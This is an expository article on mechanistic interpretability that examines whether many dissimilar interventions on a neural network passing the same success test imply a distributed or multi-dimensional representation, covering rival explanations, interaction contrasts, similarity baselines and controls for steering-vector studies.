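# What follows when many different interventions on a neural network produce the same behaviour

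## Background: interventions, representations and the inference in question

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units. Training on examples sets the network's weights, which are the strengths of the connections between units. People choose the training procedure but not what the network learns, so a network can perform a task well without anyone knowing how it computes its answers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines it as the study of a model's internal computations in relation to its behaviour.

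Much of the field's evidence comes from interventions, which are deliberate changes to a network's activations (the numbers its units compute on a given input), weights or connections. Researchers make these changes to see how the output is affected, and use a success test to measure whether an intervention has produced or removed the behaviour of interest. Often, several interventions with little in common pass the same test, and some researchers conclude that the network must hold the relevant information in a spread-out or many-dimensional form. Evaluating that conclusion requires a working picture of the network and precise definitions.

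### The transformer

Most of the relevant studies concern transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score, called a logit, for every token that might come next. A higher logit means a higher probability. The network first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that may have hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one.

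A stack of layers then updates these vectors. A standard layer has an attention module, which consists of several attention heads working in parallel, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Each takes the current vectors as input and adds its own output to them. If h is the vector at one token position, a layer does this:

h after the layer = h before it + attention output + MLP output

The MLP's input already includes what attention has just added. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector into logits.

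The running vector h is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel between all the layers that does no processing itself. At any depth, it equals the original token vector plus everything that earlier heads and MLPs have added. Whatever a component adds stays there until a later component cancels it. A change at layer 5 can therefore affect layer 30 directly or through the components in between.

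A head moves information from one token position to another, and separate computations determine which positions are involved and what is copied. An MLP works on each position by itself. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. The residual stream is a sum, but the components that take it as input are nonlinear, so the combined effect of two changes need not equal the sum of their separate effects.

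One small task, indirect object identification (IOI), recurs in this research. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, continues unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct continuation is the indirect object, "Mary". A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out any that occurs twice and giving the one left over. A common measure of success is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", which is positive when the correct name has the higher logit. The task suits the study of attention heads because the network has to move information about the names to the last position.

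### Directions in activation space

An activation vector h of d numbers is a point in a d-dimensional space called activation space. A direction in this space is a vector r of length one. The amount of h that lies along r is the dot product r·h, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For example, if r = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), the amount is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.

Directions matter because of the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network can represent a concept by a direction r, so that r·h roughly measures how strongly the concept is present and adding more of r shifts the behaviour accordingly. Researchers call whatever corresponds to a concept in activation space a "feature", whether or not it is a single direction. Barez and colleagues regard the hypothesis as a useful approximation in some settings and cite considerable evidence that it does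 not hold universally.

### Kinds of intervention

The simplest intervention adds a steering vector v to the activations at some layer:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength, and v is the same for every input. A common way to compute v is the difference in means, which is the average activation over inputs associated with the desired behaviour minus the average over inputs associated with its opposite. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) describes another method. The researcher expresses the desired behaviour as a loss function, a number that falls as the output gets closer to that behaviour, and gradient descent adjusts v until the loss is low. Unless the loss includes other terms, this method selects v only for its effect on the output.

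Ablation removes a contribution. To ablate a direction of length one, the researcher subtracts the part of h that lies along it:

h′ = h − (r·h)r

In the two-dimensional example this gives (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), whose dot product with r is zero. The part of the vector at right angles to r is unchanged. Researchers often apply the formula at every layer because, as *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) explains, later layers can write the component back if it is removed at only one.

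Ablating a whole component, such as an attention head, means replacing its output with another value, which the researcher must choose. One option is zero, which Wang and colleagues consider arbitrary because later components may rely on the head's average output as a constant offset. They instead use the average output over a reference set of sentences, which removes information that varies across the set, such as which name the head passes on, and keeps what is constant. A third option is the component's output on a different input. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports the argument for this option, which is that zeros and averages both take the network too far from activations that could actually occur.

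That third option is also a form of activation patching, in which the researcher replaces an activation in one run with its value from a run on a different input. For the IOI task, the second input might be "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to", where no name is repeated and there is no single right answer. Suppose a head's output from this run, inserted into the run on the Mary and John sentence, lowers the logit difference. Then the head's original output made a difference to the network's preference for "Mary". In symbols, the effect of replacing a set of components S on input x is

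effect = M(original run on x) − M(run on x with S replaced)

where M is the success measure. A finer version, path patching, replaces the activation only along chosen connections and leaves the component's other effects alone.

Patching can go in either direction. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) uses the term noising for the method in the IOI example above, which puts activations from a corrupted input into a clean run to find out which ones are necessary for the behaviour. Denoising puts clean activations into a corrupted run to find out which ones are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Researchers draw the same contrast for directions, treating ablation as a test of necessity and addition as a test of sufficiency. Necessity and sufficiency are relative to the set-up here, because the rest of the network responds to the change and its response is part of what the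 researcher measures.

Many patching experiments change one site at a time. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) shows mathematically which interactions between sites such experiments can miss. The remedy is to make two or more changes together, called a joint intervention, and compare the result with the effect of each change alone.

An edit changes weights instead of activations. A researcher might alter an MLP's weights so that the model gives a new answer to a factual question. The altered weights apply to every later input, so the change does not have to be repeated each time the model runs.

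A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that a researcher proposes as the part that performs a task. Researchers usually test a circuit by ablating everything outside it and checking whether the behaviour remains. Wang and colleagues set three criteria. A circuit is faithful if it performs the task as well as the whole network, complete if it contains all the components the network uses for the task, and minimal if it contains no irrelevant ones. A faithful circuit can be incomplete, which matters when several circuits for the same task all pass the ablation test.

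Probes often appear in the same papers as these methods, but a probe is not an intervention because it doesn't change the activations. It is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from them. Typically it computes w·h + b, where h is the activation vector and the vector w and number b are learned, and checks whether the result is positive. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but not whether later layers use it. A probe's direction w becomes part of an intervention only when someone ablates it or adds it to the activations.

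### Local, distributed and multi-dimensional representations

The term "distributed" comes from *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986), which contrasts two ways for a network to represent things. In a local representation, each thing has its own unit. In a distributed representation, each thing corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit helps represent many things. Both conditions are necessary, since ten units that each carry the same property and nothing else are ten copies of a local representation.

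A distributed representation can be confined to one part of a network. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart expected separate modules for very different kinds of content, such as mental images and sentence structures, with distributed patterns inside each module. They described this as "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". Evidence that a behaviour depends on one small region therefore doesn't rule out a distributed representation within that region.

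Olah (2023), in the informal note *Distributed Representations: Composition & Superposition*, argues that the term "distributed representation" covers two separate strategies, composition and superposition. For example, units that are either on or off could represent objects in four colours and four shapes. A local code needs sixteen units, one for each combination. A compositional code needs eight, four for colours and four for shapes, and a red square switches on one of each. A dense code, which Olah calls superposition, needs only four because four on-or-off units have sixteen patterns, but no single unit then represents a particular colour or shape.

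In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) use "superposition" to mean representing more features than the space has dimensions, along directions that are almost at right angles. Each active feature then makes some others look weakly active too, and a network can tolerate this interference if few features are active at once.

The colour example also shows how a probe can mislead. In the local code with sixteen units, a linear probe for "red" would succeed by adding up the four units for red objects, even though the network need not compute that sum anywhere. As Olah points out, it seems wrong to say that this code has a "red" feature.

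Olah sets aside another sense of "distributed" as trivial, but it causes trouble in practice. The architecture gives no special status to the individual coordinates of the residual stream, since rotating the whole space, and the matrices that interact with it to match, would leave the behaviour unchanged. A feature that lies along one direction will therefore usually have non-zero entries in many coordinates, and other features will have non-zero entries in each of those coordinates too. By the 1986 definition the feature is distributed over units, even though a single number, r·h, is enough to describe it fully.

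A representation can be distributed and still have only one dimension. A multi-dimensional representation uses several quantities that can vary independently and that each affect the behaviour, so a measurement along any single direction cannot fully describe its state.

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, set a stricter standard by asking whether a feature with several dimensions is just a bundle of simpler ones. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into parts a and b that are either independent or never active together. Independence here means that p(a, b) = p(a)p(b) over the inputs on which the feature is active, and a feature whose parts are never active together is called a mixture. Latitude and longitude illustrate the first condition, and a code with a separate axis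 for each breed of dog illustrates the second. A feature that no rotation and shift can split this way is irreducible. Days of the week arranged around a circle would be an example, because however the axes are rotated, the value of one coordinate restricts the other, and both are needed to identify the day.

A representation can be multi-dimensional by one standard and not by the other. If a behaviour depends on both latitude and longitude, its representation is multi-dimensional in the broad sense, but Engels and colleagues would count two one-dimensional features. A claim that some behaviour "has many dimensions" could mean either. Showing that a representation is irreducibly multi-dimensional requires evidence about how the activations are distributed over ordinary inputs, which a list of successful interventions does not provide.

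### The inference

The inference in question is that, because many dissimilar interventions produce or remove a behaviour, the network's representation of that behaviour is distributed or has many dimensions. This is appealing because, if the behaviour depended on a single quantity, one might expect every successful intervention to look like a change to that quantity. Each successful intervention that looks different then seems to reveal another part of the representation.

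The premise, however, is about what happens when someone intervenes on the network, while the conclusion is about what the network does on normal inputs when nobody intervenes. Barez and colleagues warn against the related mistake of finding one direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests and concluding that it is the only representation of refusal, or the whole of it. Similarly, twenty successful interventions do not show that there are twenty parts.

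There are many ways to stop a car. The driver can press the brake pedal or pull the handbrake, a mechanic can cut the fuel line or disconnect the ignition, and someone can park a lorry across the road. These all pass the same success test but have little visibly in common. The pedal and the handbrake can each stop the car without the other. Cutting the fuel line and disconnecting the ignition look like separate mechanisms, but both work by stopping the engine. The lorry has no part in how the car normally stops. Nobody would infer from this list that the car's motion is a pattern spread over the pedal, fuel line and lorry.

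Many different interventions could produce the same behaviour because the network's representation of that behaviour is distributed or multi-dimensional. The result would also be unsurprising if several parts of the network each carried enough to produce the behaviour alone (redundancy), if the interventions all acted through one later component or quantity (a downstream bottleneck), or if some of them worked by a route that the network does not ordinarily use (a degenerate solution).

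## Setting out the rival explanations and what each predicts

Distributed coding and independent dimensions describe how a network represents a property, redundancy and a downstream bottleneck describe how its parts fit together, and a degenerate solution describes the intervention. Several of these explanations can therefore hold at once. For example, a pattern spread over many units may feed a single readout direction, whose value the later layers use for the behaviour. To find out which explanation accounts for the success of many different interventions, a researcher needs predictions about experiments other than the original success test.

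### Five explanations

Under distributed coding, changing one unit should slightly affect the behaviour and also have some effect on unrelated behaviours that rely on the same unit. The effect on the behaviour should grow steadily as the researcher changes more of the pattern.

If the behaviour depends on several independent dimensions, changing one cannot substitute for changing another. Suppose a network uses latitude and longitude to answer questions about where a city is. Changing the latitude moves the answer north or south, and no change in longitude can undo that. Engels and colleagues considered a similar alternative definition of a multi-dimensional feature, based on whether splitting a representation into parts would reduce accuracy on a task. Interventions can test this definition more directly than their main one, but they did not adopt it because the result depends on the prompts.

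If the parts are redundant, removing one should have little effect, while removing them all should have a much larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) reports that adding random noise to the most redundant parts of a language model, as ranked by a measure of shared information, harmed performance less than adding it to randomly chosen parts. This fits the redundancy explanation, but the result would be the same if those parts contributed nothing to the task. Only removing the parts together can distinguish the two explanations.

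If the interventions all act through a downstream bottleneck, the effect of each should depend only on how far it moves the shared later quantity, and holding that quantity at its ordinary value should cancel all the effects. This claim is informative only if the quantity is low-dimensional, such as the value along one direction. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) points out that the entire residual stream at the end of a layer is a bottleneck for everything before it. Mueller sees no reason to expect bottlenecks at the level of single neurons or attention heads.

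Degenerate solutions can arise because interventions often produce activations that no normal input would. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) treats these activations as harmless if later layers are insensitive to the difference, and as harmful if they trigger a hidden pathway, which can make the result misleading. One warning sign is an effect that appears only at intervention strengths that push activations outside the range normal inputs produce.

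Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, found this pattern in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. They studied a published latent, one of the many components into which a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network, splits the model's activations. This latent tends to be more active when a question names something the model does not know about. Steering with it raised the share of such questions that the model declined to answer from 33% to 79%. Che and Li then set the latent to chosen values at a single token. A value near the top of the natural range raised the share by 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance, while the much higher value that steering reaches raised it by 12. A direction for refusing instructions raised refusals by 29 points at a natural value, so their method can detect such effects. The experiment shows that the latent's natural values at that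 token account for little of the behaviour, but it doesn't identify how strong steering works.

Ablations also vary in strength. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, measured this strength on a scale based on pairs of true and false statements. At +1 a component has its normal value for the current statement, at −1 it has its value for the opposite statement, and 0 is the midpoint. Setting a component's actual value to zero puts it at a different point on the scale for each pair. The response was nearly linear between −1 and +1 for 68 of the 81 later directions they examined, and it levelled off beyond −1. Two ablations that look alike can therefore differ in strength, and a researcher who tests each at only one strength may mistake this for a difference in mechanism.

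The table gives the predictions for each explanation taken alone.

| Explanation | Single interventions | Joint interventions | Graded strength | Ordinary operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed coding | One unit has a small effect, with side effects on other behaviours | Effects of changing different units roughly add up | Behaviour changes steadily with the share of the pattern changed | Each unit varies with this property and with others |
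| Independent dimensions | Each quantity changes the behaviour in its own way | One quantity cannot stand in for another; the interaction can have either sign | Each quantity has its own response curve when the others are fixed | The quantities vary separately, and each matters |
| Redundancy | Removing one part does little; one part is enough without the others | Removing all the parts does much more than the sum of the separate effects | Little happens until the remaining parts fall short of what the behaviour needs | The parts carry the same information, or some stand by as backups |
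| Downstream bottleneck | Each intervention works to the extent that it moves the shared quantity | Fixing the shared quantity cancels every intervention | Results for all interventions fall on one curve when plotted against the shared quantity | The shared quantity tracks the behaviour on normal inputs |
| Degenerate solution | Adding something works, but removing it from normal runs does little | Disabling the normal route leaves the effect in place | The effect often appears only outside the natural range | The route is inactive or makes no difference |

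### Series and parallel

Two non-overlapping parts of a network can both be necessary for a behaviour because they are successive steps in a single route. Ablating either part then abolishes the behaviour, so it can seem to be present in two places. *How to use and interpret activation patching* gives an invented example in which a network completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together by raising the logit of "Prize". Corrupting the output of either the head or the neuron stops the behaviour.

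When routes run in parallel, by contrast, removing one leaves the behaviour unchanged. Mueller illustrates this with a standard philosophical example in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same time, and either rock alone would have broken it. Non-overlapping parts that are each sufficient for a behaviour suggest parallel routes, provided that each still works with the other switched off. This condition matters because, in the Nobel example, restoring the neuron's output also brings back "Prize" while the head's output is corrupted, even though the neuron depends on the head on normal inputs.

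The choice of experiment affects which structure a researcher finds. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call parts in series an AND gate, parts in parallel an OR gate, and parts whose contributions sum an ADDER gate. They show that methods that break parts recover complete AND gates but can miss members of OR gates, while methods that restore parts recover complete OR gates but can miss members of AND gates. Both recover complete ADDER gates. A researcher who only breaks parts one at a time will therefore tend to find parts in series and overlook parts in parallel. Neuroscientists face the same problem. According to *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain*, researchers might have overlooked a brain region that can trigger recall of a memory, because earlier studies had found recall possible without it.

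Che and Li measured necessity and sufficiency separately for directions that distinguish familiar from unfamiliar names. They paired questions about the two kinds of name and swapped the value along the direction. To test sufficiency, they gave a familiar name the value of an unfamiliar one. In Llama 3.1 8B, this reproduced 89% of the normal difference in how often the model declined to answer. The reverse swap, which tests necessity, removed only 7% of the difference. In Gemma 2 2B, the figures were 27% and 61%.

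Redundancy could explain the Llama result, since other parts of the model might carry the same information. It also predicts that restoring the direction after upstream damage should bring back most of the behaviour, but doing so reversed only 26% of the damage. Che and Li note that later components may have compensated for the changes, making these effects look smaller than they are. The asymmetry therefore doesn't settle which explanation is right.

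### The interaction contrast

Four measurements of the behaviour are enough to compare two parts, A and B. They are y0 with nothing removed, yA with A removed, yB with B removed, and yAB with both removed. The interaction contrast is

I = y0 − yA − yB + yAB

This is the same as (y0 − yA) − (yB − yAB), the drop in y from removing A while B is working minus the drop from removing A once B is gone. If both parts help the behaviour, a positive I means that each matters more when the other is working, and a negative I means that each matters more when the other is missing.

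| Arrangement | y0 | yA | yB | yAB | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Parallel | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Additive | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

In the series case, removing A after B has no effect because the behaviour is already gone. In the parallel case, A's contribution shows only after B is removed. In the additive case, A contributes 0.5 whether or not B is removed.

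Epidemiologists use the same formula, under the same name, to test whether two risk factors do more harm together than separately, as *Identification of an additive interaction using parameter regularization and model selection* explains. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) applies it to attention heads with the sign reversed. It tests 36 pairs of heads in GPT-2 small on the task of choosing between "Mary" and "John". Each pair has one head that helps detect the repeated name and one that relies on this information. In the convention used here, *I* was positive for all 36 pairs, from 0.004 to 0.503 in logit difference, as a series arrangement predicts. Main and backup heads show the opposite pattern as a group. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), removing eleven of them together lowered the model's preference for the correct name by 1.30, while their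 separate effects add up to only 0.67.

The sign of I does not identify the arrangement if one part harms the behaviour. Suppose A contributes 1, and B subtracts 0.5 but only when A is working. The behaviour then measures 0.5 with both parts intact, 0 without A, 1 without B and 0 without either. I is −0.5, as it could be under partial redundancy, even though B cannot replace A. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found this relationship between some heads that help with the task and two that push towards the wrong name. Removing one of the helpful heads halved the harm from each of the two harmful ones. Researchers should therefore report all four values as well as I.

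A value of I near zero can also mislead. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction between a component and the paths that bypass it has an upper bound, which depends on the size of the change to the component, the size of the change to the bypass, and how far the later layers depart from a linear response. Two small interventions may therefore appear additive even if larger ones would interact.

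Testing only pairs can also miss redundancy. If any one of three parallel parts is enough to produce the behaviour, removing two leaves it intact. Every pair then gives I = 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0, although removing all three abolishes the behaviour. The number of combinations doubles with each added part, so testing them all soon becomes impractical.

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, studied a network that played the arcade game Space Invaders and was small enough to search thoroughly. They removed its neurons and connections one at a time and in many combinations. Removing one particular neuron had almost no effect, but cutting only that neuron's connection to itself did more damage than any other single change. Yet the same neuron had the highest Shapley value, which measures a neuron's average contribution across different combinations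 of removals. The result shows that single removals can mislead, but the network is tiny compared with a language model, so it doesn't show how often they mislead in larger systems.

### How a pass mark changes the result

A pass/fail test can make an additive arrangement look like a chain or like redundancy. Suppose A and B each contribute 0.5 to a score, so that the four values are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. If the pass mark is 0.8, only the intact network passes. The results become 1, 0, 0, 0, as in the series case, and I is 1. If the pass mark is 0.4, the same network still passes after losing either part, so the results become 1, 1, 1, 0, as in the parallel case, and I is −1.

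This is a practical problem because, as Mueller notes, circuit studies often apply a threshold to graded effects to decide what to include. He also expects that when several components contribute to the same effect, their contributions will usually add up. Chen and colleagues describe a version of the same error in their own method, which sorts connections by whether they pass a breaking test, a restoring test or both. If the thresholds for the two tests do not match, the method mistakes some ADDER gates for AND or OR gates.

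A graded measure has no pass mark, but it can still distort I. Suppose two heads each add 2 to the logit difference between "Mary" and "John", and the measure is the probability of "Mary" when these are the only options. If the logit difference without the heads is 0, the probability is about 0.98 with both heads, 0.88 with either one and 0.5 with neither, so I is −0.28. If the logit difference without the heads is −4, the probabilities are 0.5, 0.12 and 0.02, so I is +0.28. I is nonzero in both cases even though the heads' contributions to the logit difference are exactly additive.

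*How to use and interpret activation patching* favours logit differences for this reason. It says that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 or by 40 percentage points, depending on the starting probability. But a patch that merely damages the network can also raise the logit difference by lowering the wrong answer's logit, so the two logits are worth checking separately.

Biologists meet the same problem when they combine mutations. *Epistasis facilitates functional evolution in an ancient transcription factor* lists thresholds for calling a protein functional among the causes of apparent interactions between mutations. In one dataset in *The simplicity of protein sequence-function relationships*, almost every variant had the lowest measurable value. A purely additive model explained 1% of the variation, but 97% once it allowed for a floor and a ceiling on measured values.

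*Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests* explains that any non-linear rescaling of an additive quantity creates interactions, but that an interaction that reverses an effect's direction can persist on every scale. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found such a reversal in GPT-2 small. Ablating the heads outside the known name-choosing circuit lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact and raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was gone. A poor choice of scale is unlikely to explain this change of sign.

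### How far the finding shifts the odds

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result supports one explanation over another. It is the probability of the result under the first explanation divided by its probability under the second. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the probability of many different interventions succeeding is 90% if the representation is distributed and 80% if there is a downstream bottleneck. The ratio is 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125. Someone who began with even odds should raise their probability that the representation is distributed from 50% to about 53%.

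Finding more interventions of the same kind adds less evidence than it may seem. Ten independent results, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.125, would multiply the odds by about 3.2, but interventions on the same network, judged by the same success test, are not independent. If a researcher uses an optimiser to search until an intervention passes the test, success may be almost equally likely under every explanation, which would put the ratio close to 1.

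A test can give much stronger evidence when the explanations predict different results. Suppose that fixing one later quantity at its ordinary value cancels the effects of all the interventions, and that this outcome is 80% likely with a bottleneck and 10% likely with redundancy. These numbers are also invented, but their ratio of 8 means that a single experiment with this outcome would raise the probability of a bottleneck from 50% to about 89%.

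### What follows by logic alone

If interventions at two different sites, or along two different directions, both pass the success test, then we can conclude without assigning any probabilities that neither is the only one that works. Any claim that the first successful intervention was unique is therefore false. This result doesn't show whether the network normally uses either site, or whether the two interventions act through the same quantity later in the network.

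If non-overlapping parts of a network can each produce the behaviour while the others are switched off, no single one of them is necessary for it under those conditions. Steering the behaviour successfully through each part does not show this, because one part may work by acting through another. If removing either of two parts abolishes the behaviour while the other is intact, neither is sufficient without the other in that setting. The two parts are then not redundant with each other, although each may contain redundant parts of its own.

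## Checking that the interventions differ and that they do the same thing

These conclusions assume that the interventions differ from each other and have the same effect. Both assumptions need to be checked by measurement, and each measurement needs a chance level for comparison.

### Measuring difference

The usual measure for two vectors v and w is cosine similarity:

cos(v, w) = (v·w) / (|v| |w|)

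Here |v| is the length of v. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for orthogonal vectors (those at right angles) and −1 for opposite ones. The cosine of two random directions in d dimensions averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is about 0.016 for d = 4,096, the width of the residual stream in Llama 3.1 8B. A cosine of 0.1 is more than six standard deviations above that average, so two vectors with that cosine are probably related, even though they are nearly orthogonal and only 1% of one vector's squared length lies along the other.

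This chance level treats every direction as equally likely. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, so vectors computed from them may overlap for reasons that have nothing to do with the behaviour. A fairer baseline is the cosine between vectors computed in the same way for unrelated behaviours.

Cosines also depend on the coordinates. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal, but tripling the first coordinate turns them into (3, 1) and (3, −1), whose cosine is 0.8. If the next layer divides that coordinate by three, the output stays the same. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) notes that invertible linear transformations preserve the information in a representation but can change its cosines. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (2024) shows that in some simple linear models the freedom to rescale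 coordinates makes cosines arbitrary. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) replies that cosines are meaningful when training rules out such rescalings. Many language models rule out some rescalings because they divide the residual stream by a multiple of its length before each module, and stretching one coordinate would change that length.

For sets of parts, such as two circuits, the usual measure is overlap (intersection over union), the number of shared parts divided by the number in at least one set. Two random sets of sizes a and b, drawn from n parts, share ab/n parts on average. Two random sets of 20 from GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads share about 2.8, an overlap of roughly 0.07. If both methods select heads only from the last four layers, which contain 48 heads, the expected overlap rises to about 0.26. An observed overlap of 0.25 would be well above chance in the first case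 and slightly below it in the second. Larger sets also overlap more by chance, since any two sets of 100 of the 144 heads must share at least 56.

Neither measure shows whether two interventions affect the logits differently. For small changes to the activations, the Jacobian J gives an approximate answer. Each entry of J is the slope of one logit with respect to one coordinate of the activation, so adding a small vector v changes the logits by about Jv. If only the first column of J is nonzero, adding equal small multiples of (1, 1) and (1, −1) has about the same effect, even though the two vectors are orthogonal.

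*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov et al., 2026) works out this relationship for the latents of sparse autoencoders. When J is the same for every input, the similarity of two latents' effects on the output is the cosine between their directions after multiplication by J, times a measure of how much the latents are active together. A steering vector has the same strength on every input, so for two steering vectors v and w the second factor is 1 and the similarity is cos(Jv, Jw).

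Researchers need to compare the effects of larger interventions directly, by recording the activations at a later layer with and without each intervention and comparing the differences. This works for ablations, patches and edits as well as vectors. Orthogonal vectors can cause nearly parallel changes a few layers later, as happens with a set of vectors that each make a model write code. The similarity between these changes should be compared with the similarity between changes caused by random vectors of the same length, since later layers may turn many different disturbances into similar changes. The choice of layer also matters, because two interventions that produce the same output tend to cause similar changes just before the output, however they affected earlier layers.

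### Measuring sameness

Similar pass rates are the weakest evidence that two interventions do the same thing. If each succeeds on 80 of 100 prompts, they may succeed on the same 80 or have as few as 60 in common. If their successes were independent, they would have about 64 in common. Finding the actual overlap requires comparing the results prompt by prompt.

Two interventions that pass the success test on the same prompts may still change the output differently. A fuller comparison uses the probabilities of all possible next tokens. If these are p under one intervention and q under the other, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q), is zero only when p and q are identical. Researchers should also measure how far each intervention moves the output from its normal distribution. If the two outputs are about as far from each other as from the normal output, the interventions have little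 in common beyond passing the test.

Side effects can reveal further differences. For example, two vectors may make a model equally polite while only one makes it less accurate. Testing on unseen prompts matters most for interventions found by an optimiser, because they may depend on peculiarities of the prompts used in the search. Similarly, a stricter success test can distinguish between candidate circuits that all pass a lenient one.

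Failing to find a difference does not show that there is none. Many studies report Cohen's d, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the individual scores, and by convention treat values below 0.2 as negligible. With 100 independent scores in each group, the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.28 either side of the estimate, so an observed d of 0.1 is compatible with anything from −0.18 to 0.38. To show equivalence, the researcher must decide beforehand how large a difference would matter and then find that the whole interval lies within that limit. For a limit of 0.2, this takes about 200 scores per group even if the observed difference is zero. Using the same prompts in both groups can reduce that number if the paired scores are correlated.

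### Controls

The most basic control is to run the network with no intervention. Two vectors that have no effect will produce the same scores, and only a comparison with the network's normal output can distinguish them from two vectors that both work.

A second control is a random intervention of equal size. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) compares vectors that switch a model's output language with random vectors of the same length. The random vectors usually did much less, but with them some larger Qwen models drifted substantially towards English. Random vectors can also benefit from tuning. In *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026), vectors computed for each language scored 65.87 on a set of multilingual maths problems, against 62.43 for random vectors of the same length. In a related comparison on another dataset, the gap was at most 1.29 points, which the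 paper attributes partly to the search over layers, strengths and positions. A random control should therefore get as much tuning as the vector under test.

Equal size is easy to get wrong because vector lengths differ greatly between models. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports maximum lengths of about 24 in a Llama 3.2 model and 1,150 in a Qwen 3 model. A random vector of length one would be less than a thousandth as long as the longest Qwen vector. Lengths also vary between behaviours in one model. A difference in means is short when the differences for individual examples point in different directions and cancel, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains.

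*Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) handles this by rescaling vectors to a common length before comparing them. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) instead sets the size as a fraction c of the length of the activation itself:

h′ = h + c|h| (v/|v|)

As with ablations, comparing steering interventions at only one strength can mislead. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) proposes that activations settle into preferred regions, and that steering can fail by stopping short of such a region or going past it.

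### Venkatesh and Kurapath's test of steering vectors

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that a model's outputs cannot single out one steering vector. Their argument uses the null space of J, which is the set of vectors v0 for which Jv0 = 0. For any such vector,

J(v + v0) = Jv + Jv0 = Jv

To first order, v and v + v0 therefore have the same effect on every logit. If the null space contains a nonzero vector, it contains infinitely many, so infinitely many vectors have the same first-order effect as v. For example, if the output depends only on the first two of three coordinates, changing the third does not change the output.

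Venkatesh and Kurapath tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they computed v, the difference in mean activations between the two sides of 50 pairs of contrasting prompts, and added it at the middle layer. Automatic classifiers scored the outputs from 0 to 1. The main test used 100 new prompts to compare v with v + v⊥, where v⊥ was a random unit vector orthogonal to v. They ran it with 10 random vectors per trait and then with 50. They also compared v with the first principal component, the direction along which the activations for the same prompts vary most.

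| Trait | Model | Mean size of d, 10 random vectors | Mean size of d, 50 random vectors | Cosine between the two methods' vectors | d between the two methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | Llama | 0.059 | 0.124 | +0.198 | +0.230 |
| Formality | Qwen | 0.151 | 0.119 | +0.144 | +0.141 |
| Politeness | Llama | 0.159 | 0.243 | +0.317 | +0.088 |
| Politeness | Qwen | 0.120 | 0.095 | +0.267 | +0.252 |
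| Sentiment | Llama | 0.104 | 0.265 | −0.539 | +0.191 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.150 | 0.291 | +0.205 | +0.005 |
| Truthfulness | Llama | 0.085 | 0.108 | +0.084 | −0.112 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.092 | 0.185 | −0.321 | −0.096 |
| Agreeableness | Llama | 0.186 | 0.080 | −0.333 | −0.073 |
| Agreeableness | Qwen | 0.156 | 0.121 | +0.239 | −0.024 |

Venkatesh and Kurapath treat values of d below 0.2 as equivalence. All ten results with 10 random vectors meet this standard, but three of the results with 50 vectors and two of the comparisons between methods do not. Most of the values in the main test are close to what chance would produce, since two sets of 100 independent scores from the same distribution would have an average absolute d of about 0.11. Adding v⊥ therefore had little detectable effect.

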